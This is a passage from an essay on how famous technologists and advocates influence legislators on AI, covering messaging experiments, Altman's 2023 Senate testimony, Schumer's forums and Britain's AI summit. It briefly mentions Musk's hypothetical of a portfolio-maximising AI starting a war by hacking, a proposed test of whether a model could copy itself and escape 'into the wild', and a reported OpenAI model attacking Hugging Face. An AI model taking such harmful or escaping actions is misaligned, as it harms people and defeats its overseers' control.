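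Both figures are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on the share of control offices that engaged. Schiff and Schiff don't give that share in the paper's abstract or their public summary. If ten in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 per cent increase would mean between three and four more offices in every 100. If one in 100 had engaged, it would mean one more office in about 300. An advocate deciding whether to spend a month collecting stories would want to know the share.

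The links may also explain part of the difference. Apart from the webinar, control offices had only an organisation's website to click on. A story about a man arrested by mistake is more tempting than that, whatever the reader thinks of AI policy.

Some state legislatures meet for about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Offices in the better-resourced legislatures engaged much more with the emails, as did offices in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but were the least likely to take it up. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because large staffs and earlier AI laws were not randomly assigned. Bigger offices may have engaged more because they have more people to read email. The higher engagement in states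 without AI laws also suggests that the same emails would get less engagement today, now that legislators almost everywhere are considering AI bills.

### What a click shows

A click shows that somebody in the office, possibly an aide, was curious enough to look, which is much less attention than a hearing or a debate requires. It doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, or in which direction. A legislator could read about Robert Williams and decide that the police need better software. The experiment also didn't measure whether the offices that clicked later introduced bills or voted differently.

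In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues randomly varied the invitations to a webinar that Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford research programme, held in April 2021 for local politicians in six countries. They tracked clicks among the 5,298 politicians who opened the invitations. Five days after the webinar, a second email offered a link for joining a United Nations campaign in which cities pledge to bring their net emissions to zero. Politicians showed more interest in the webinar when the invitation came from a climate scientist or stressed short-term benefits, but they were no more likely to click on the pledge link.

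Only local opinion seemed to have a lasting effect. Some of the American invitations included polling on support for climate policy in the politician's county. Politicians who received these figures were more likely to click where support was higher, while those who didn't receive them showed no such pattern. The same tendency appeared in responses to the pledge 19 days after the first email, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Voters' views may have influenced these officials for longer than the sender's credentials did.

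Stories can also lose legislators' support even when they attract interest. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators. The researchers expected stories to help, but found that they could reduce support. Childcare is a more familiar subject than AI was in 2021, and legislators who already have opinions may argue with a story instead of learning from it. If so, stories about AI may become riskier for advocates as legislators make up their minds.

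### Expert evidence and legislators' opinions

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested opinions more directly, in a national survey of US local and state policymakers. He showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings would suit Republicans and others Democrats. He compared policymakers who saw the evidence with others who did not, and compared the same people's answers before and after they saw it. In both comparisons, policymakers' opinions moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

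*Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, by Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, found the study almost perfectly replicable. A more recent experiment with US local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can shift their attitudes.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants legislators to follow the evidence on AI, but they apply best to questions that experts have largely settled. Researchers can count reports of voice-cloning fraud, but they have no comparable record for loss of control over AI, and prominent scientists publicly disagree about how likely it is. A legislator who wants to defer to experts on that risk must first decide which ones to believe, and Lee's survey did not test that. Legislators can also lose votes and allies by supporting a bill, a risk they don't face when changing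 an answer on a questionnaire.

### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured legislators' public support for real bills. He worked in an unnamed US state legislature with a staff member of its Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills affecting veterans. Zelizer randomly picked four of the bills for each legislator, and the staffer explained them in a private meeting, covering the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law. This produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

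Legislators cosponsored 8.1 per cent of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5 per cent of those on which they had one. This is a relative increase of about two-thirds and an absolute increase of 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. Roughly one extra cosponsorship for every 19 briefings is still a large effect for a short conversation.

The briefings appear to have done more than tell busy legislators that the bills existed. Zelizer looked separately at bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of by then. If the briefings only raised awareness, they should not have affected cosponsorship of these bills, but they raised it by 5.8 points, compared with 5.2 points for bills that did not reach the floor.

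One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the staffer criticized it in briefings. The sponsor later corrected the error, but legislators who had heard about it remained about 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single bill picked out afterwards. Still, this is a rare case of information changing votes, and the information made legislators more cautious about a cause that almost all of them supported.

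The briefings had most effect on legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same sponsor's other bills, and little on those who rarely did. If briefings on AI work in the same way, a technologist's visit may give a sympathetic senator the confidence to cosponsor a bill but have little effect on an opponent. In an analysis that added a second year of data, Zelizer found that legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague also became more likely to cosponsor. This effect was nearly 80 per cent as large as that of being briefed directly by the staffer. The finding fits the earlier evidence that legislators rely on colleagues who know a subject, and it means that counting only the people a technologist meets would understate the technologist's reach.

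Veterans' bills in this state received unusually little attention. None of the 579 lobbyists registered there represented a veterans' group, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, so legislators had few other sources for the information the staffer provided. Anyone briefing Congress on AI in 2026 competes with lobbyists who work for several of the world's richest companies, so one more briefing would probably have less effect.

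### The same facts from a staffer and an advocate

The year after Zelizer's first experiment, he and two colleagues returned to the same legislature to compare the staffer with an outsider. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the outsider as a disabled veteran who had once interned there. He was well known to members and interviewed them on his public-access television show, which makes him the nearest thing to a celebrity in any of these experiments. He met 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him, and the staffer met 25 of 29. Both gave the same information about the same bills.

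The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the chance assignment of some already popular bills to him. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators found a non-partisan staffer more credible than a campaigner. That is plausible, but the experiment had only one person in each role, so the staffer may have been better at explaining bills.

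In three further experiments, Camp and colleagues worked with professional lobbyists for higher education in a north-eastern state. The lobbyists sent legislators research on budget items such as student aid, and asked them to endorse the items on Twitter. The research made no measurable difference. Over two years, legislators who never received it endorsed the items 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for those who received it in both years. In the last experiment, no legislator endorsed the items, with or without the lobbyist's message.

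All four experiments began after the proposals had been drafted, so they don't show that lobbying doesn't work. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a legislature is deciding what to take up or how to word it. Famous technologists often appear at that stage, testifying before a bill exists or proposing clauses for one. The setting may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

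Across the six countries, the climate scientist's invitations attracted more interest from politicians than a local councillor's, the opposite of what Pereira and colleagues had expected. The United States was the exception, with officials responding less to the scientist and Republicans accounting for most of the difference. American parties have fought over climate science for years, so some Republicans may have seen the scientist as a member of the other side. A computer scientist warning about AI has a more receptive audience as long as the parties have not divided over AI in the same way.

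### Famous names and the public

The experiments with politicians used messengers whom few people outside their field would recognise. Tests involving famous technologists have used members of the public.

The most relevant study is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which looked for ways to make people take catastrophic risks seriously. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July, it tested the argument that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had issued warnings while running companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

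For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the names of the three famous men with the story of the OpenAI model that had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a sizeable persuasive effect, which the earlier one apparently lacked, and that people stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

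The comparison is loose, however. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, published no figures, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. The tests also came before several company heads called for regulation in the autumn of 2026, so they can't show how conservatives received those appeals. The results seem to conflict with the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, in which Republican legislators gave more weight to private companies than Democrats did. But legislators who respect a company's view of business may not respect its chief executive's view of catastrophic AI risk, and Republican legislators may differ from conservative voters.

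Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A politician could therefore find public backing for safety rules even if no one, famous or not, had persuaded voters that AI might kill them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers similar evidence. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

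People can also believe a famous person's warning about a danger without trusting that person to deal with it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) asked people about Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental existential risk. Many found the warning persuasive, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Legislators could likewise treat a technologist's alarm as a reason to act but ignore the technologist's preferred bill.

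The effect of a speaker's fame is hard to separate from the effect of what they say. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, asked American voters how far they agreed with quotations about AI, without naming the speakers. The quotations came from Altman, the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the pope and next with Hawley. Because voters didn't know who was speaking, the technologists' lower scores reflect their arguments, not their reputations. Testing the same words under different names would show how much a reputation adds.

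Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages about AI in a representative US survey. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. The abstract describes the design but not the results.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults a favourable message about AI's effect on the environment, an unfavourable one, or none, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable message raised people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by about 29. Changing the messenger altered these effects by about two points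 at most. Among the many other outcomes, the messenger made a significant difference only to people's interest in buying a refrigerator with AI in it.

So for the public, what a message says seems to matter far more than whether a scientist or a journalist delivers it. But the scientist and the journalist were identified only by profession, and neither stood to gain from being believed. A famous company head's name attracts attention, and listeners know that the company's fortunes depend on what legislators do.

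### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have sent legislators the same message about AI from a famous person and from an unknown one. A think tank could run one by writing to state legislators about a pending bill, with Geoffrey Hinton's signature on half the letters and an obscure professor's on the rest, and then counting the replies, meetings and cosponsorships. If Hinton's letters led to more meetings but no more cosponsorships, that would suggest that fame helps a person get meetings but does little to win support for the bill.

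Such an experiment would be harder to run in Congress, which has only 535 voting members, and few company heads would agree to call members chosen at random. The college lobbyist who worked with Camp and colleagues was willing to choose at random among about 210 ordinary legislators, but kept the party leaders out of the experiment because he needed to be certain of contacting them. Experiments are therefore likely to leave out the legislators whom a famous technologist is most likely to meet.

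## The US Senate in 2023: Sam Altman's testimony and the closed AI forums

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI threatened civilisation. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a similar warning, saying the technology could go "quite wrong". Nobody has tested the effect of fame directly by sending legislators the same warning about AI from a famous person and an unknown one. But Musk was at least as famous as Altman, so the response to his speech gives some idea of what fame achieves when politicians have little other reason to think about AI.

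### Elon Musk's warning to the governors in 2017

In the interview transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk mainly argued that governments would regulate AI too late if they waited, as they normally do, until people had been harmed and the public had protested for years. He thought this delay had been bearable for cars and drugs, whose failures hurt some people, but would not be for AI, which could hurt everyone. He added that companies had to race to build AI or let competitors crush them, so only a regulator with power over all of them could make them slow down, though he did not propose a bill.

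Musk first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017).

More than thirty governors attended, and Inverse reported that the room went quiet after the warning. Musk was pressed to explain by John Hickenlooper, then governor of Colorado, who later became a senator and said he uses AI for everything. Musk described an AI whose goal was to raise the value of a share portfolio. It might buy defence stocks and then start a war by hacking an airline's systems to route a plane over a war zone and sending a false tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead.

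Little seems to have come of Musk's warning. For *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025), NBC News contacted nearly 20 of the governors who had attended. Only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia remembered the session in any detail, and he said Musk had scared many of his colleagues. Another governor recalled only that Musk was worried about AI, and the man who had run the governors' association at the time did not recall the speech at all. None of these accounts connects the warning with a bill, though after eight years a governor could have acted on it and forgotten where it came from.

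Musk had access to powerful politicians, including President Barack Obama, but his efforts to get AI regulated produced no law. He called those efforts "futile" in a September 2018 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, saying "Nobody listened" (TimesLIVE, *Don't blame the dagga*, 2018). According to Fortune (2023), he later said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation instead of promoting his companies.

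By 2023, ChatGPT had given politicians a reason to pay attention to AI. At the start of Altman's hearing, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said it could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

### Altman's meetings with members of Congress

Many members of Congress were already looking for someone to explain AI to them. In March 2023 the Congressional AI Caucus invited members to a briefing by IBM and a non-profit, acknowledging in the invitation a "clear lack of understanding of what AI is". Axios (2023) reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had met Altman, that Representative Don Beyer spoke to him periodically, and that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind were also talking to policymakers. Altman soon became the most prominent of these industry visitors.

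By early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January he had previewed GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, at an off-the-record breakfast. In March he told Representative Ted Lieu that AI could cut the working week from five days to one. In early May he discussed ideas for regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

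The largest of these events was a dinner for Altman and about 60 House members, hosted the evening before the hearing by Lieu and Mike Johnson, who became Speaker that autumn. Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours. He had it write a bill to name a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. Speaker Kevin McCarthy had already taken some House members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course (Goba, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*).

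Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to letting the head of a company facing regulation put on a "magic show" for the regulators. Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, quotes her advising politicians to "resist the urge to be impressed". Members learned from the demonstration that ChatGPT could draft a passable bill, but they could not have learned much from it about the more powerful systems that Altman would ask them to regulate the next morning.

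### What Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the subcommittee's chair, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

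Altman stated his proposals most clearly in an answer to John Kennedy of Louisiana, published in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He wanted safety standards that required a model to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild". He also wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether models met the standards.

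Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law would define the models that needed a licence. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power used to build a model, though the threshold would have to change over time, for example as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. His examples were manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. Open-source projects and small companies with weaker models would face lighter rules.

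When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that a licensing scheme could cover so much, Altman told her it was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at that time. Artificial general intelligence is usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By his own account, then, OpenAI's products at the time did not need the licence he was asking for. His position is reasonable for someone who believes the worst dangers lie ahead, but the company also gave up little by taking it.

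Altman opposed the six-month pause that an open letter had called for in March 2023. He preferred safety standards to what he called a "calendar-clock pause", though he expected developers would sometimes need to stop when they found something they did not understand.

### How the senators treated him

Richard Durbin, the full committee's chair, called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Cory Booker of New Jersey called Altman "Sam". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told CNBC (2023) that the praise sounded almost like "celebrity worship" and that fans don't ask hard questions.

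Some senators pressed Altman. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its product harmed him, and Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to commit not to train AI on musicians' work without their consent. He said creators should benefit but did not commit. Ossoff warned him that the subcommittee would judge harshly any technology that harmed children. Hawley told The New York Times afterwards that senators should not be "too laudatory" of OpenAI yet.

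One exchange suggests that misunderstanding was a bigger problem than friendliness. Blumenthal read out Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered at length about jobs and did not correct him. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not name any.

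Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, read a warning about extinction and took it to be about jobs, even though he had discussed AI with Altman in private. But later in the hearing, he said that the dangers from more capable systems might be closer than many people thought.

### Whose idea the agency was

The order in which people spoke makes the idea of a licensing agency harder to attribute, though press accounts associated it with Altman. His opening statement suggested licensing and testing but didn't mention a new agency. Durbin then asked Marcus which existing agency could deal with AI, and Marcus said the country probably needed a new one at Cabinet level. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which has a commission that licenses plants, and asked Altman whether an agency would be the simplest solution. Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". He put an agency at the top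 of his list for Kennedy only after these exchanges.

Peter Welch of Vermont told the hearing that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the previous year, when he was in the House, and would reintroduce it in 2023. The bill appeared two days after the hearing, so observers could easily have credited it to Altman.

IBM's Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, through existing regulators rather than a new agency. Graham could not understand how anyone could think this was enough for such a transformative technology. When Booker pressed Montgomery, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, but her main advice was to give regulators the skills and resources to do their jobs.

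The senators had other doubts about a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and would not cover some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. Blumenthal warned that without scientific expertise, even ten new agencies would fail because the companies would "run circles around them". Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licences could favour established companies like OpenAI. Altman had told Welch that rules could burden small companies more than his own, so he wanted the pressure on the leading developers.

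In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation, which Blumenthal later said he could trace in part to Altman and other witnesses. It called for an independent body to license and audit developers, which resembled Altman's plan. But it would have covered sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for models like that. On this point, which mattered most to OpenAI's existing business, the framework was stricter than Altman had asked for. It also covered models used in high-risk situations such as face recognition, which was closer to IBM's position, and said that people should be able to sue AI companies, as Hawley wanted. The framework was an outline and not a bill, and Congress did not enact it.

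### Whether the industry shaped senators' assumptions

Companies can also influence what legislators take for granted, even without getting a particular clause adopted. Leach (2026) makes this argument in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which studies the subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings, from Altman's testimony to a September 2024 hearing with former industry insiders. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes to find beliefs about AI that speakers shared.

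Leach found three beliefs about AI. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits, which makes its present harms seem acceptable. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to stop it is futile. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building AI that carries American values and that strict rules would help China. In Leach's account, industry representatives put these beliefs forward and senators adopted them, often dropping the qualifications. For example, Altman had said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change but could not do so yet. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

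The transcript of the first hearing complicates this. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. He may have heard it from Altman in private, or read it in almost any newspaper. Leach also quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", alongside a similar remark by Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third, so Booker cannot have taken the idea from Dally's testimony.

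Senators were also firmer than Altman in saying that no pause was possible. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait". Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem. Altman, who ran a leading AI developer, had an obvious interest in this belief, but others in the room held it independently of him.

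Leach's criticism of Altman and Blumenthal goes too far in places. Leach says neither was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI's development or limit the companies' power. But Altman agreed that an agency should be able to take away a developer's licence, and Blumenthal said the law should restrict or ban some uses. Leach also concludes that the hearings obscured or ignored existing harms. But at the first hearing, senators asked about election misinformation, copyright, local news, privacy and children, and Altman remarked near the end that they had spent most of their time on current risks.

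The other witnesses did more than repeat the industry's assumptions. Marcus said that nobody yet knew whether AI's benefits would outweigh its risks, and he wanted a safety review before any company released a product to 100 million people. At the second hearing, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave some of the most optimistic testimony, estimating that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, though he too had signed the letter calling for a pause.

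Leach's argument about who was invited is better supported. The paper exaggerates when it describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Of the 21 it lists, eight represent the industry alone and three more have partial ties. But those eight still make up 38 per cent of the list, while corporations supplied only about 9 per cent of witnesses in the much larger set of hearings that Ban, Park and You studied. The list includes no trade unionist and nobody who testified as a victim of AI.

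The order of the hearings supports Leach too. In May 2023 Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to CNBC that Congress had started with corporate interests when it could have "asked them last". She testified in September 2024 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024), at the last of the six hearings.

Leach did not measure how often each kind of speaker expressed each belief, or what senators believed beforehand. The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not that senators learned this from executives.

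### Schumer's closed forums

By April 2023, a month before Altman testified, Schumer was preparing to regulate AI. He thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. Between September and December, he held nine AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from invited guests in private. According to Fortune (2023), he hoped the executives who attended would give senators realistic direction on regulation.

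Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai of Google, Altman and Jensen Huang attended the first forum at the Capitol on 13 September. The 22 guests also included union and civil rights leaders and a few researchers who study AI's harms, so the range of interests was in some ways wider than at the subcommittee's hearings. More than 60 senators attended, far more than come to hear most famous witnesses. Musk said afterwards that the meeting might prove very important for the future of civilisation. Schumer said that guests had raised bias, job losses and even "doomsday scenarios", and that only government could put guardrails in place.

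Reporters and the public could not watch, and senators could submit questions only in writing. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts objected to letting technology billionaires address senators in private without facing tough questions. Hawley did not attend and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

Privacy can make executives more candid and lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment. But the May hearing showed the value of public questioning. Marcus pointed out that Altman was avoiding a question, and Graham brought out a disagreement between OpenAI and IBM that a written question might not have revealed. Without a public transcript of the forums, it is also much harder to tell whether a guest's suggestion ended up in the senators' conclusions.

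Other critics thought senators were relying too heavily on executives. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability from elected representatives to the industry. West has a point, since members of Congress regularly legislate on medicines and aircraft without knowing how to make them. But Blumenthal's question about jobs suggests that some of them did need help understanding AI.

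The forums led to a roadmap, which Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published in May 2024. It recommended that Congress raise spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) instead gives the $32 billion as a three-year total for both development and safeguards. The roadmap did not call for a licensing agency, and it left committees to write most of the rules. The spending target was its most definite recommendation and the one AI companies had least reason to oppose.

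ABC News reports that there was "little follow up". Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes that Congress stalled on privacy and social media before it stalled on AI. Warner hosted a dinner for Altman and more than a dozen senators on the evening of the 2023 hearing. In September 2026 he said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", which is almost exactly what Musk had told the governors.

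### Altman's change of position in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate commerce committee with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach and calls this a notable shift for Altman. In 2023 he had proposed that an agency license powerful models, but he now told the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead.

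Altman gave competition as his main reason. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted AI built on freedom and transparency to prevail over an authoritarian kind, and said this would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. When Welch asked him in 2023 about the dangers of an agency, he first said that it might slow American companies and let China move faster. He treated this then as a risk to manage while setting up a licensing system, but by 2025 he treated it as a reason not to have one.

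Politics may explain the change better than the technology does. Altman had wanted licences for future models more powerful than GPT-4, and such models were arriving by 2025, which should have strengthened his case. But Republicans now controlled the Senate, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the title of the hearing began with "Winning the AI Race". OpenAI also needed far more energy and computing power than it had two years earlier, and wanted the government's help to get them. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind, but someone telling each committee what its majority wanted to hear would have testified much as he did both times.

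Senators treated Altman deferentially again. Fortune reports that Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said she had never heard of AI "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact. Yet she had described one at the 2023 hearing, where she said she had asked ChatGPT where voters should go to avoid long lines at a polling place in her state and it had sent them to a made-up address. Blumenthal and Chris Coons of Delaware both used the word at that hearing. Klobuchar took a particular interest in what AI might do to elections, but the word was apparently still unfamiliar to her after two years of briefings, forums and hearings.

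### How far the contact got

Altman had the most effect on the first step, getting lawmakers' attention, but much of what he is credited with was already under way. Schumer had started work on AI, the AI Caucus was organising briefings, and another Senate committee held its own AI hearing on the morning he testified. The release of ChatGPT explains most of this activity. Altman's company built ChatGPT, but that influence came through a product rather than his testimony. He probably did reassure lawmakers that they could regulate AI without fighting the industry. By early August, Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating AI.

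There is no good evidence that Altman caused anyone to introduce a bill. Welch's bill predated his testimony, and Klobuchar had introduced hers, on AI in political advertisements, shortly before it.

The best case for Altman's influence rests on the wording of Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which included licensing and audits. Blumenthal gave him some of the credit, and Altman was the first person at the hearing to suggest licences. But Marcus and Graham supported them as well, and other people were promoting strict rules for powerful models less visibly. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, whose salaries came from an organisation concerned about catastrophic risk. Kingdon would have expected such people to affect the choice of solutions more than a famous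 witness does.

No law resulted, and Congress did not create a licensing system in the two years when Altman publicly favoured one, so his later opposition cannot have prevented it.

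## Britain, 2023 to 2026: company heads at the summit, campaigners in Parliament

On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, at Downing Street. Eight days earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences. Within six months Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and set up a public institute to test powerful models. About a year after the summit, staff of a small campaign group called ControlAI began writing to MPs and peers, most of whom had never heard of it.

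The company heads and the campaigners approached people with different powers. A British prime minister can call a summit or create an institute without a vote in Parliament. Backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, can introduce bills but rarely get them passed unless the government agrees.

### The open letters of March and May 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the first letter in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

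On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Bengio, Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton. Signing committed the company heads to little, because the statement called for no particular action, whereas the pause letter had called on their companies to interrupt their main work.

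No leading laboratory paused, but the extinction statement is still useful to people who want AI regulated. In January 2026, when the statement was more than two and a half years old, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed it, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

### Sunak's summit and the AI Safety Institute

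A week after the pause letter, Sunak's government published plans to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law for the time being. In late April it announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. A month later Sunak met the three company heads and, according to the official account, they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to existential threats. The extinction statement appeared six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

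In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models but said he would not rush to regulate, because the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, though no law required them to. Musk attended the summit, and on the second evening, after it had ended, Sunak interviewed him in front of an audience in London. Musk predicted that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary. The interview gave both men publicity but didn't affect what the governments had agreed.

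The order of events suggests that the company heads had some influence. In March the government's main concern was to avoid holding back innovation, and two weeks after the Downing Street meeting Sunak was organising a summit on safety. But the government had set up the taskforce that later became the institute a month before the meeting, so the meeting cannot have prompted it. The release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and Sunak's wish for Britain to lead the world on AI safety were also pushing him towards a summit. Only the company heads, though, could offer their own attendance and access to their models.

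The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, still operates. Lord Leong, replying for the government in January 2026, said it had tested more than 30 frontier models. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), its American counterpart has about an eighth of the institute's budget. But the institute's testing still depends on voluntary agreements. The crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko complained about this in a second debate that January (Hansard, 2026). He wanted the government to consider giving the institute a basis in law and compelling companies to provide access to their models.

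This result does not quite fit any of the four steps. The institute employs staff and spends public money, which is much more than attention, but ministers created it without a bill.

### The binding law that never came

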